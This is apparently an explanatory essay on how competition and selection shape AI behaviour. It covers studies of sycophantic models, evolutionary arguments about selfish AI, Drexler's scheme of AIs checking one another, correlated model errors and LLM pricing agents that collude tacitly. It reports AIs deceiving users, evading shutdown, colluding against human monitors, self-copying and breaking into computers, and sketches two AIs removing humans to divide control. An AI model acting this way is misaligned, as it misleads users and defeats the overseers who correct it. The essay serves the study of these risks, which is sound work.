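People seem to like flattering models when they ask for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, both to be competent and to be moral.

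*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 500 participants had short conversations with three unlabelled AIs, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so a minority of users do select for honesty.

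Flattery is less popular in other settings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy first and changed its mind only for a good reason. Two sycophantic versions flattered users to different degrees, and a default version had no special instructions. On a set of factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%.

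About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss topics like a four-day working week or to get feedback on their emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the default on any of these ratings. The default already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so there may have been little to gain from more flattery.

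These results suggest that competition for users would push models towards a pleasant, fairly agreeable manner, but well short of GPT-4o's excesses. That is still a problem, since the default version gave up many correct answers under pressure. The most sycophantic version gave up nearly all of them, yet participants did not rate it significantly lower for trust. Users can hardly select against errors they don't see, and participants had little chance to see these because they were discussing opinions and emails rather than checkable facts.

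Some of the preference for agreement is also harmless. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three large collections of human judgments about AI answers and finds that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the strongest preferences for validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A user whose opinion is correct is right to prefer a model that agrees. Training on such data need not produce a model that flatters users if the developer can separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement.

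Attachment makes users worse at this kind of selection over time. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom talked to an AI every other day about matters such as relationships and careers. By the end, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.56 for users of the impartial AI.

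The users of the sycophantic AI became slightly less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people. These effects are small and come from a short study in which the AI had no memory of earlier conversations. The effects matter because friends and relatives often point out bad advice. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

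### How a market selects for a trait nobody wants

GPT-4o's users gave the ratings that shaped the model, but in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, wrong answers spread even though nobody rewarded them. Each run lasted 25 rounds and began with 20 agents that differed only in their instructions. In every round, each agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

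Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, they were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, with no fine for mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a reworded version of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors. The researchers ran each market ten times.

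| Market | Average agent in round 1 | Profit per round | Average agent in round 25 | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% accurate | −215 | 94% accurate | +70 |
| Charge per token | 309 tokens | −209 | 160 tokens | −60 |

In the market that charged per token, an agent that writes 309 tokens a round loses 309 − 100 = 209 units each time. It has 164 units left after four rounds and goes bankrupt in the fifth. At 160 tokens, it loses only 60 units a round and lasts until the 17th. To survive all 25 rounds, it could write at most 140 tokens a round, so it was still under pressure to write less when the experiment ended.

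Accuracy in this market fell to 10% as the agents reasoned less. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the market with fines told agents to double-check their calculations. Biologists call two traits correlated when they share a cause, so that selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect.

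In the neutral control, where the researchers removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but it may be that rewriting tends to make instructions more thorough. If so, some of the improvement in the market with fines came from rewriting rather than selection. It would also be even more likely that selection caused the collapse in the other market, since rewriting alone would have raised accuracy.

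A real customer would probably abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The buyer in this market paid for every answer and never checked any, so the result is most relevant to work that buyers can't easily judge. The researchers also didn't test a market that priced both length and accuracy, as many real markets do in some form. But the mechanism would apply to GPT-4o. If answers that please people also tend to be uncritical, selecting for pleasing answers will produce uncritical ones too.

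### Training models to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model played 20 customers, voters or readers, who compared two messages at a time and explained their preference. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version of the experiment, on the audience's comments too.

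The table shows the results for that version. The first column of figures gives how often the trained model beat the untrained one, where 50% would mean no improvement. The other columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to contain false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Contests won | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
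| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. El and Zou also found that both models produced more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts.

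Most of the rates remained low. The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the abstract was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always require deception. The effect on sales appeared with real people as well as simulated customers. The trained Llama's pitch won 56.2% of 925 comparisons by real people.

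The design left the audience almost no way to punish a lie. The simulated customers saw two pitches but not the product description behind them, so they couldn't tell an invented feature from a real one. A real shopper who received the wrong watch case could return it and leave a bad review, though a voter who believed a false claim about an opponent might never learn it was false. A next experiment could give the audience the facts after each choice and test whether the models became more honest.

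### Natural selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to produce problems much worse than flattery. His 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, those differences lead some to survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many versions, keep the successful ones and base new versions on them.

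In Hendrycks's scenario, companies hand more and more decisions to AIs because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. A careful company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and has some extra options, so it will generally perform better, and competitors copy it. AIs that deceive people, gather power and avoid being switched off spread in the same way, even if no company set out to build them and some developers keep making altruistic AIs.

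Even a slight advantage could be enough for an unscrupulous AI to take over a market if generations are short. If it starts with 1% of the market and its numbers grow 1% faster per generation than those of its scrupulous rivals, it will reach 99% in about 920 generations. That would take 23,000 years with 25-year human generations, but two and a half years with a new version every day. If fines and lost customers instead made it 1% less successful than its rivals, its share would shrink, so the outcome depends on whether breaking the rules gives it an overall advantage.

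In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AIs will follow. Dog breeding also meets those conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think selfishness evolves when selection is blind and individuals reproduce outside anybody's control. AIs don't reproduce by themselves. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and left offspring.

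Hendrycks's supporters could answer that an intelligent AI would realise what its breeders wanted and pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would need to be selfish already to have a motive for pretending, so the pretence does not explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair point about natural selection, but it gives little reason to rely on users to choose safe AIs, because selecting AIs by how they appear will not remove bad goals they acquired in some other way.

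The philosophers also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred dogs to fight and may breed AIs for war. The GPT-4o episode and El and Zou's experiments both count as domestication by the philosophers' definition, because people controlled which models survived. They got flattery and false claims because the measures of success they chose rewarded such behavior. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, cites the pressure on AIs to be helpful and obedient "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic" as evidence that domestication works. It does show that breeders, not AIs, are in charge, but it also shows that breeders can get more of a trait than is good for them.

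### The exchange over evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took the opposing view in an article published on April 20, 2026, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AIs spread through open environments and human control erodes. They warn that selection in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating and deception, even among very simple programs, and that several current techniques are moving AI in that direction.

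Boudry quotes and answers several of their objections to the comparison with dogs. One is that farmers bred animals for traits like fur colour or milk, which don't affect whether humans can control the animal, while developers breed AIs for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The example is weaker than it sounds, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, whereas companies want AI agents that send messages, spend money and write software.

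Another objection is that nobody controls the breeding as a whole. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, platforms and criminals can modify it and keep the versions that suit them, perhaps because those versions hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people improved crops without a central plan. Different breeders want different things, so they are unlikely to all produce the same selfish AI. Boudry grants that platforms that select for engagement may cause harm, as tobacco companies did with addictive cigarettes, but he blames human motives rather than blind evolution.

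That answer settles who is to blame, but it doesn't make users safer, just as knowing that a person designed a cigarette doesn't make it safer to smoke. In the network scenario, a thousand developers who profit from harmful traits in their AIs are a serious problem whether or not the process counts as natural selection.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even controlled breeding can go wrong because people can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour are likely to miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. If 500 million people then each have one conversation a week with the model, it will fail about 5,000 times a week. Müller and colleagues also pointed out that AI systems have already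 copied themselves without explicit prompting and, in one experiment, broken into other computers to do so.

Responding in *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry conceded that judging AIs by their behaviour is risky, but noted that breeders judged dogs this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Boudry also criticised the biologists' appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that excessive caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops had led to deaths. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Boudry thinks that some will probably escape anyway, and that defenders will use domesticated AIs to help contain them, as they have contained computer viruses.

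The main disagreement is therefore about how close AI is to escaping its breeders' control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators measure this by assessing whether the whole system around a model has become able to evolve, in addition to testing what the model can do. Without such thresholds, each side can keep finding examples that support its intuition.

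### When selection favours real friendliness

Competition has made some dangerous products safer. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which compete partly on their safety records and investigate every accident thoroughly. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades under strict regulation, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

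Three things helped in aviation. A crash is impossible to miss, investigators can usually work out who was responsible, and the passengers who choose the airline are the ones in danger. A rough formula shows why AI needs all three. Suppose that a harmful shortcut earns an AI company 10 units and does 100 units of damage. Let *v* be the chance that somebody notices the damage, *b* the chance that they trace it to the right company, and *s* the share of it that falls on buyers, who then leave or demand compensation. The shortcut loses money if

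*v* × *b* × *s* × 100 > 10.

If all three are 90%, the company's expected loss is 73 units, which gives it a strong reason not to take the shortcut. If any one of them drops to 10%, the expected loss falls to 8 units and the shortcut becomes worth taking. Two strong conditions don't make up for a very weak third unless the damage is very large compared with the gain.

GPT-4o's flattery met all three conditions, since users could see it, knew which company was responsible and were the ones it misled. Milder flattery is much harder to see. Political disinformation fails mainly on the last condition, because the lie benefits the campaign that pays for the AI and harms the public. When several companies' agents work together on a task and something goes wrong, buyers may notice the damage but not know which company to stop using.

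Rules can partly make up for this. Pilgrim and colleagues' market fined agents for their errors, and Google DeepMind's proposal for regulated markets of AI agents would do something similar on a larger scale. But somebody has to recognise an error before an agent can be fined for it. The experimenters could do that because they knew the correct products. Buyers of legal advice or scientific research often won't know the correct answer, and as the work gets harder for any human to check, they will have to rely on other AI systems to check it.

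## Drexler's proposal that AI systems check one another

People who cannot judge an AI's work can ask a second AI to check it, but this helps only if the second AI reports what it finds. Some researchers expect very capable AIs to side with each other, in which case twenty would be no safer than one. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent this collusion by choosing the systems and their roles carefully. In a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that in about 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea. He set it out in a 2019 report that also offered a different picture of superintelligence.

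### Superintelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described superintelligence as a growing set of services, each of which performs a limited task, rather than the single mind with its own goals that people usually imagine. One service might translate documents, another might design aircraft parts, and others might test the designs. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent mind could do, including developing new services. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services.

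Drexler uses translation as one example. A perfect AI translator would need extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives. But its task starts with one text and ends with another, and training that rewards both quality and efficiency would not encourage it to use computing power for anything else. A system could therefore have broad knowledge of the world without pursuing any goals in it.

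AI could still improve very quickly under this model, because AI research consists of many separate tasks that AI can take over one at a time. Drexler expected the improvement to happen across a whole research system, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined one AI that redesigns itself. In Drexler's system, stable programs build other stable programs, and developers can test each one before they release it. Customers might order agents from the system for particular jobs, but the research process wouldn't depend on those agents.

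Drexler also argued that general-purpose agents would offer little that a set of services could not. In a 2023 review of his 2019 report, he conceded that language models had made such agents easier to build than he had expected, and that developers would probably build them. He also warned in the report that services themselves could empower malicious people and help someone build a dangerous agent.

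Drexler's argument about collusion appears in the same report as his services model but does not depend on it. One objection was that narrow services would be too weak to matter unless one of them contained a general intelligence, which somebody would then have to align. Drexler replied that this confused his two arguments. In the argument about collusion, the systems can have any level of intelligence, and any of them might be deceptive.

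### What makes collusion difficult

If people ask a superintelligent system how to make AI safe but suspect that it might lie, they could ask other systems to check the answer. Those systems might all support the same lie, and Section 20 of Drexler's report lists conditions that make it easier or harder for them to do so. The table follows his 2025 version, which adds the row on communication.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
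|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Participation | Some of them are enough | One defector ruins it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any two can communicate | Only through limited channels |
| Interaction | Repeated, with visible actions | Single decisions, mostly unseen |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the circumstances | Many lack this knowledge |

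Drexler thinks that engineers have practical reasons to choose the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. To get good answers, they would ask several systems for proposals and several others to criticize those proposals. They would also give each system only the information it needs and start it from the same state every time, with no memory of earlier questions. Repeated meetings made cooperation worthwhile in the laboratory games, so Drexler would remove the repetition wherever cooperation among AIs could harm people.

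The first two conditions in the table depend on each other. Suppose each system has an independent 30% chance of being willing to join a plot, and the plot needs five members. If there are only five systems, the chance that all are willing is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If there are 20 systems and any five are enough, the chance rises to 76%. If all 20 have to take part, the chance is practically zero. More systems therefore make people safer only if a single honest one can stop the plot. One reader of Drexler's argument similarly argued that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel can find enough allies more easily in a large one.

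*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* applies the approach to large projects. AI systems compete to propose plans, and humans choose among them with advice from other AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitor the work and report to humans. Drexler compares this to how large organisations already work. No part of the arrangement needs to be trustworthy, provided the parts do not work together to deceive people.

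### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Drexler posted a revised version of Section 20 on LessWrong in 2022, and Yudkowsky replied with what he called the standard argument against it. He imagined 20 entities much smarter than the humans who set them against one another. He saw "a certain hubris" in expecting them to defect if all 20 would do better by cooperating. He argued that, even without an ingenious strategy, each could estimate how the others reason and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

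Humans would be left out of this bargain even if the AIs had nothing in common except intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that the AIs could predict one another by modelling each other's thinking, whereas humans couldn't model the AIs well enough to know which promises they would keep. If humans could, they wouldn't need 20 AIs to watch each other. They could bargain with one AI, or build one they knew would cooperate.

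Drexler did not think this refuted his proposal. He had claimed only that some arrangements of AIs would resist collusion, and one arrangement that fails doesn't disprove that. Rejecting the whole approach would require something close to a proof that every arrangement fails. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody would produce such a proof. He wrote that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would surely fail to cooperate, but that what matters is which kinds of AI people can build with current methods before it is too late.

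Another commenter thought Drexler's standard of proof was unhelpful, because researchers have to decide which approaches are most likely to work. The commenter thought copies of one model were reasonably likely to collude and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler agreed that researchers should weigh such considerations. He suggested treating several copies as a single source of information and using systems that are not copies for roles such as critic and auditor.

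The disagreement also concerned what an AI is. Drexler thought that people who speak of "superintelligences" are assuming unified minds with lasting goals. He pointed to language models, which learn to predict text and can imitate an agent without being one. A system that answers a question and keeps no memory of it has no obvious use for an alliance. This describes a model that answers single questions better than it describes the agents that companies now sell, which pursue tasks over many steps. Drexler's argument therefore applies most clearly to systems that people would have to choose to build.

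Yudkowsky was willing to believe that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but he asked how people would use them to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems limited in time and resources could still excel at engineering, planning and simulated conflicts between attackers and defenders. People could use them to build strong physical defences before any dangerous system existed. Drexler compared this plan to reinforcing the table and "bolting it to the floor", where Yudkowsky had spoken of flipping it.

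Finishing the defences first would avoid the late start that can cause a defender to lose in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. But Drexler also wrote that the defenders could restrict the resources available to future adversaries. Anyone who could do that to every other state and company would have much of the power of a singleton. The plan might therefore protect a network of AIs by ending the rough equality among the people who control them.

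Yudkowsky thought that a system made for one engineering task would be safer than AIs assigned to watch each other. An AI that designs molecular machines has no need to think about people or other AIs, so its makers could shut the project down if the AI started to, whereas AIs that look for deception have to understand it. He considered both approaches very likely to fail. Commenters questioned whether the technology he had in mind was as feasible as he assumed.

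Another commenter proposed that systems would have an incentive to be honest if people stopped using any model they caught lying, because one truthful system could expose all the liars. If each of the other 19 systems has an independent 5% chance of telling the truth, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, so a system would be more likely to stay in use if it told the truth. Yudkowsky's reply to Drexler implies that these chances would not be independent, because if all 20 systems reason in the same way and know it, they may all lie or all tell the truth.

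### Whether different goals keep AIs apart

Some commenters argued about whether AIs with different goals could have anything to agree on. One said that two AIs that each want to remake the universe in their own way are in a zero-sum game, in which anything one gains the other loses. So any alliance between them, the commenter said, would end when one became strong enough to overpower the other. Another replied that the game is not zero-sum if humans can switch both AIs off.

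The table shows the second commenter's reasoning, with a value of 1 for controlling the universe.

| Outcome | Value to first AI | Value to second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second AI takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two AIs remove the humans and toss a coin for the universe, each has an expected payoff of 0.5, which is better for both than being switched off. The game is therefore not zero-sum, since in a zero-sum game the total payoff would be the same for every outcome and no bargain could help both players. Yudkowsky endorsed this reply.

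The first commenter answered that humans are a third contender. One AI and the humans could agree to remove the other AI and divide the universe, and on these numbers they would gain just as much. Since the gains are equal, which alliance forms would depend on who can trust whom and on what the humans still have to offer. The dispute therefore returns to Yudkowsky's claim that AIs would understand each other better than humans understand them. The first commenter was more hopeful, because a few of the 20 might partly share human values and form an alliance that protected people.

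Drexler's purpose therefore requires AIs with opposed goals, as his table specifies, and not just different ones. Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubted that anyone could build them with current training methods. Developers can reward one system for its proposals and another for each flaw it finds in them, but the second system may learn some other goal that happened to earn the reward in training. Making sure it learns the goal of finding flaws is a smaller version of the alignment problem.

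David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, took a position between the two. Drexler convinced him that people could make collusion very unlikely, but he thought this would take careful design and many systems. For a setup with only two AIs and few constraints, he sided with Yudkowsky and expected the probability of collusion to approach 100% as the AIs became more capable. His example of such a setup was debate, a proposal in which two AIs argue against each other so that a less capable judge can decide which one is right.

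Dalrymple also prefers methods in which the AIs affect how quickly people get an answer but not whether it is correct. In some mathematical search programs, for example, an AI can suggest where to look next. A bad suggestion wastes time, but the program accepts an answer only if it passes a fixed test. AIs in that role have little opportunity to mislead anyone, even if they all want to. But many important questions, such as whether a new law would be wise, have no fixed test.

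### When every reviewer misses the same flaw

Reviewers can fail together without colluding. Suppose that five AI systems review a plan, and each misses 20% of the dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the share of flaws that all five miss is

0.2⁵ = 0.03%.

Now suppose that a tenth of the flaws are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because they all learned from the same texts. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, so it must miss one-ninth of the remaining flaws. The share that all five miss is

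0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ = 10%.

The shared blind spot makes the panel about 300 times as likely to miss a flaw, although no individual reviewer has become any worse.

| Reviewers | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

If reviewers share a blind spot, a second reviewer is well worth having, but a fourth adds almost nothing. Drexler's condition that there be many systems therefore helps little without his condition that they be different.

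Researchers often measure this overlap as a correlation, where 0 means two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they make the same mistakes. Any two reviewers with the blind spot have a correlation of 0.44. The correlation would also be 0.44 in a much safer case, where no flaw is invisible but 36% are difficult, and each reviewer independently misses five-ninths of the difficult flaws and none of the rest. Each reviewer would still miss 20% of all flaws, but only 1.9% would get past all five reviewers, and only 0.1% would get past ten.

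Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail at once, so that rate has to be measured directly.

### How often different models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurement of shared mistakes, using answers from more than 350 models. In one collection of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that trend continues, AI reviewers will become less independent as they improve.

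The closest match to the five reviewers is a panel of nine. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the one most often given by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

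9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on the same 5.1% of questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question in 1,000. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Overall, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

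Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people isn't always wrong. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions, about twice as many as the models.

The gap between models and people is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A government that asked all three models about a dangerous policy would learn little more than if it had asked one.

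Chen measured how often all the models in a much larger group fail together. On competition mathematics, 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the share expected from the correlations between them. They all failed 7.9% of programming tasks and 12.7% of science questions that required a written answer. They never all missed a science question in multiple-choice form, perhaps because with 67 models at least one usually guesses correctly. The mathematics figure rests on only 17 problems, and a few of those may have faulty answer keys, since the strongest models find problems of this kind easy.

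Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing families does so little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

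*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If both error rates are 20%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers the rate of shared errors to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to read whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

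They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. In the worst case, this test showed that at least 11% of the claims that pairs of models both accepted in their written answers were false. The true figure was as high as 37%. The test misses a shared error when both models accept a false claim and consistently reject claims that contradict it.

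These results show that using models from several companies isn't enough to get the diversity Drexler's design requires. They don't test the design directly, because the models all had the same job and saw the same information, whereas Drexler would give them different training, knowledge and roles. The results also concern unintentional mistakes, and nobody knows whether models that share mistakes would also share goals.

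Majority votes may also understate what a panel can do, because in Drexler's design one good critic is enough. In the 2026 benchmark reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

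When models disagree, it is hard to know which one to believe. Chen tried several programs that choose the model most likely to be right on each question, and they did hardly any better than always using the best model. Blocking a plan whenever any reviewer objects would avoid the choice but create false alarms. If each of five reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound plans, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will object to 23% of them. A dissenting critic is therefore most useful when it can prove its point. It can prove that a program is faulty by finding an input that makes it crash, but it usually can't prove that a legal opinion is wrong.

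### Prices that rise without an agreement

Shared errors can look like collusion, but some AI systems also learn to act together for their own benefit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for cases where algorithms push prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude. The first clear demonstrations used simple learning programs that repeatedly set prices and kept whatever had earned the most. In experiments that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, such programs learned to punish a seller that cut its price and then return to the high price.

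Language models need none of the long training those programs required. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices after a short instruction to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and nobody had told them anything about coordinating. Their written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war.

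Lee extended the experiment to four sellers and four models, each the cheapest its company offered. Every product cost 1.00 to make. Competition would lead to a price of 1.33, while a monopolist would charge 2.05. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price, each would earn 0.20 per round. If one cut its price to 1.50, it would earn 0.34 and the others would earn 0.08 each. The sellers had a strong incentive to undercut each other, but they played 200 rounds and could see everyone's recent prices.

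When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. Four Gemini sellers captured 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition. Markets that combined Gemini with another model were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini started with high prices and the others followed. Mixed markets with Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

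*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two AI sellers that cared about future profit settled on a price of $1.80. When one of them cared only about the current round, the average price fell to $1.62. This drop is significant even if the price did not reach the competitive level, and it supports Drexler's view that opposed goals matter more than different brands of AI.

The pricing games meet several of the conditions that Drexler said would make collusion easier. There are few sellers, they meet repeatedly, they can see one another's actions, and they all gain from high prices. The results are consistent with his argument, but they also show that AIs can coordinate without exchanging messages, so limiting communication is not enough to prevent collusion. Ordinary markets also meet these conditions without anyone having chosen them. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that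 automated pricing is already widespread on Amazon, where much of the competition is between programs.

Evidence from real markets is consistent with this. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adds that the software raised margins only where there was more than one station. Weaker competition is a more likely explanation than better estimates of demand, which should also have helped stations without a local competitor.

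Such pricing is generally legal, because the law usually defines collusion as an agreement between parties, and two programs that arrive at a high price separately may not have made one. In the American cases so far, people agreed on prices first and then used software to carry out the agreement, as a group of poster sellers on Amazon did.

Telling the programs not to collude does not seem to be enough. According to Lee, a written prohibition didn't reduce collusion in the *Institutional AI* experiments, but an outside mechanism that enforced the rules did. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of identical models.

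## Google DeepMind's proposal for regulated markets of AI agents

The experiment in *Institutional AI*, in which outside enforcement reduced price-fixing where a written ban had failed, builds on a broader proposal from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents trade with one another in markets whose rules reward safe behaviour and limit the damage from unsafe behaviour. They think the network itself could be the most dangerous system, and that developers may miss this danger if they test only individual systems.

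### Intelligence that arises from a network

Most safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as a single system that its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues describe another possibility, "patchwork AGI", in which many agents, none of them generally intelligent, could together do anything a person can do. For example, a group of agents could produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. Agent A might ask Agent B to find news and company filings, Agent C to extract the figures and Agent D to analyse them. Agent A would then write the summary.

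One reason to expect such networks is that they can cost less than a single general model. If a project has 100 small tasks and the best general model costs $1 per task, using specialised agents for 90 of them at 5 cents each cuts the total from $100 to $14.50. Common standards that let agents find and use one another's skills reduce the cost of combining agents.

People might not notice when such a network became generally intelligent. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a better orchestrator, the program that divides up a job and assigns the parts. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Overseers could also look for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. If there is no clear threshold, they would have to watch the trend.

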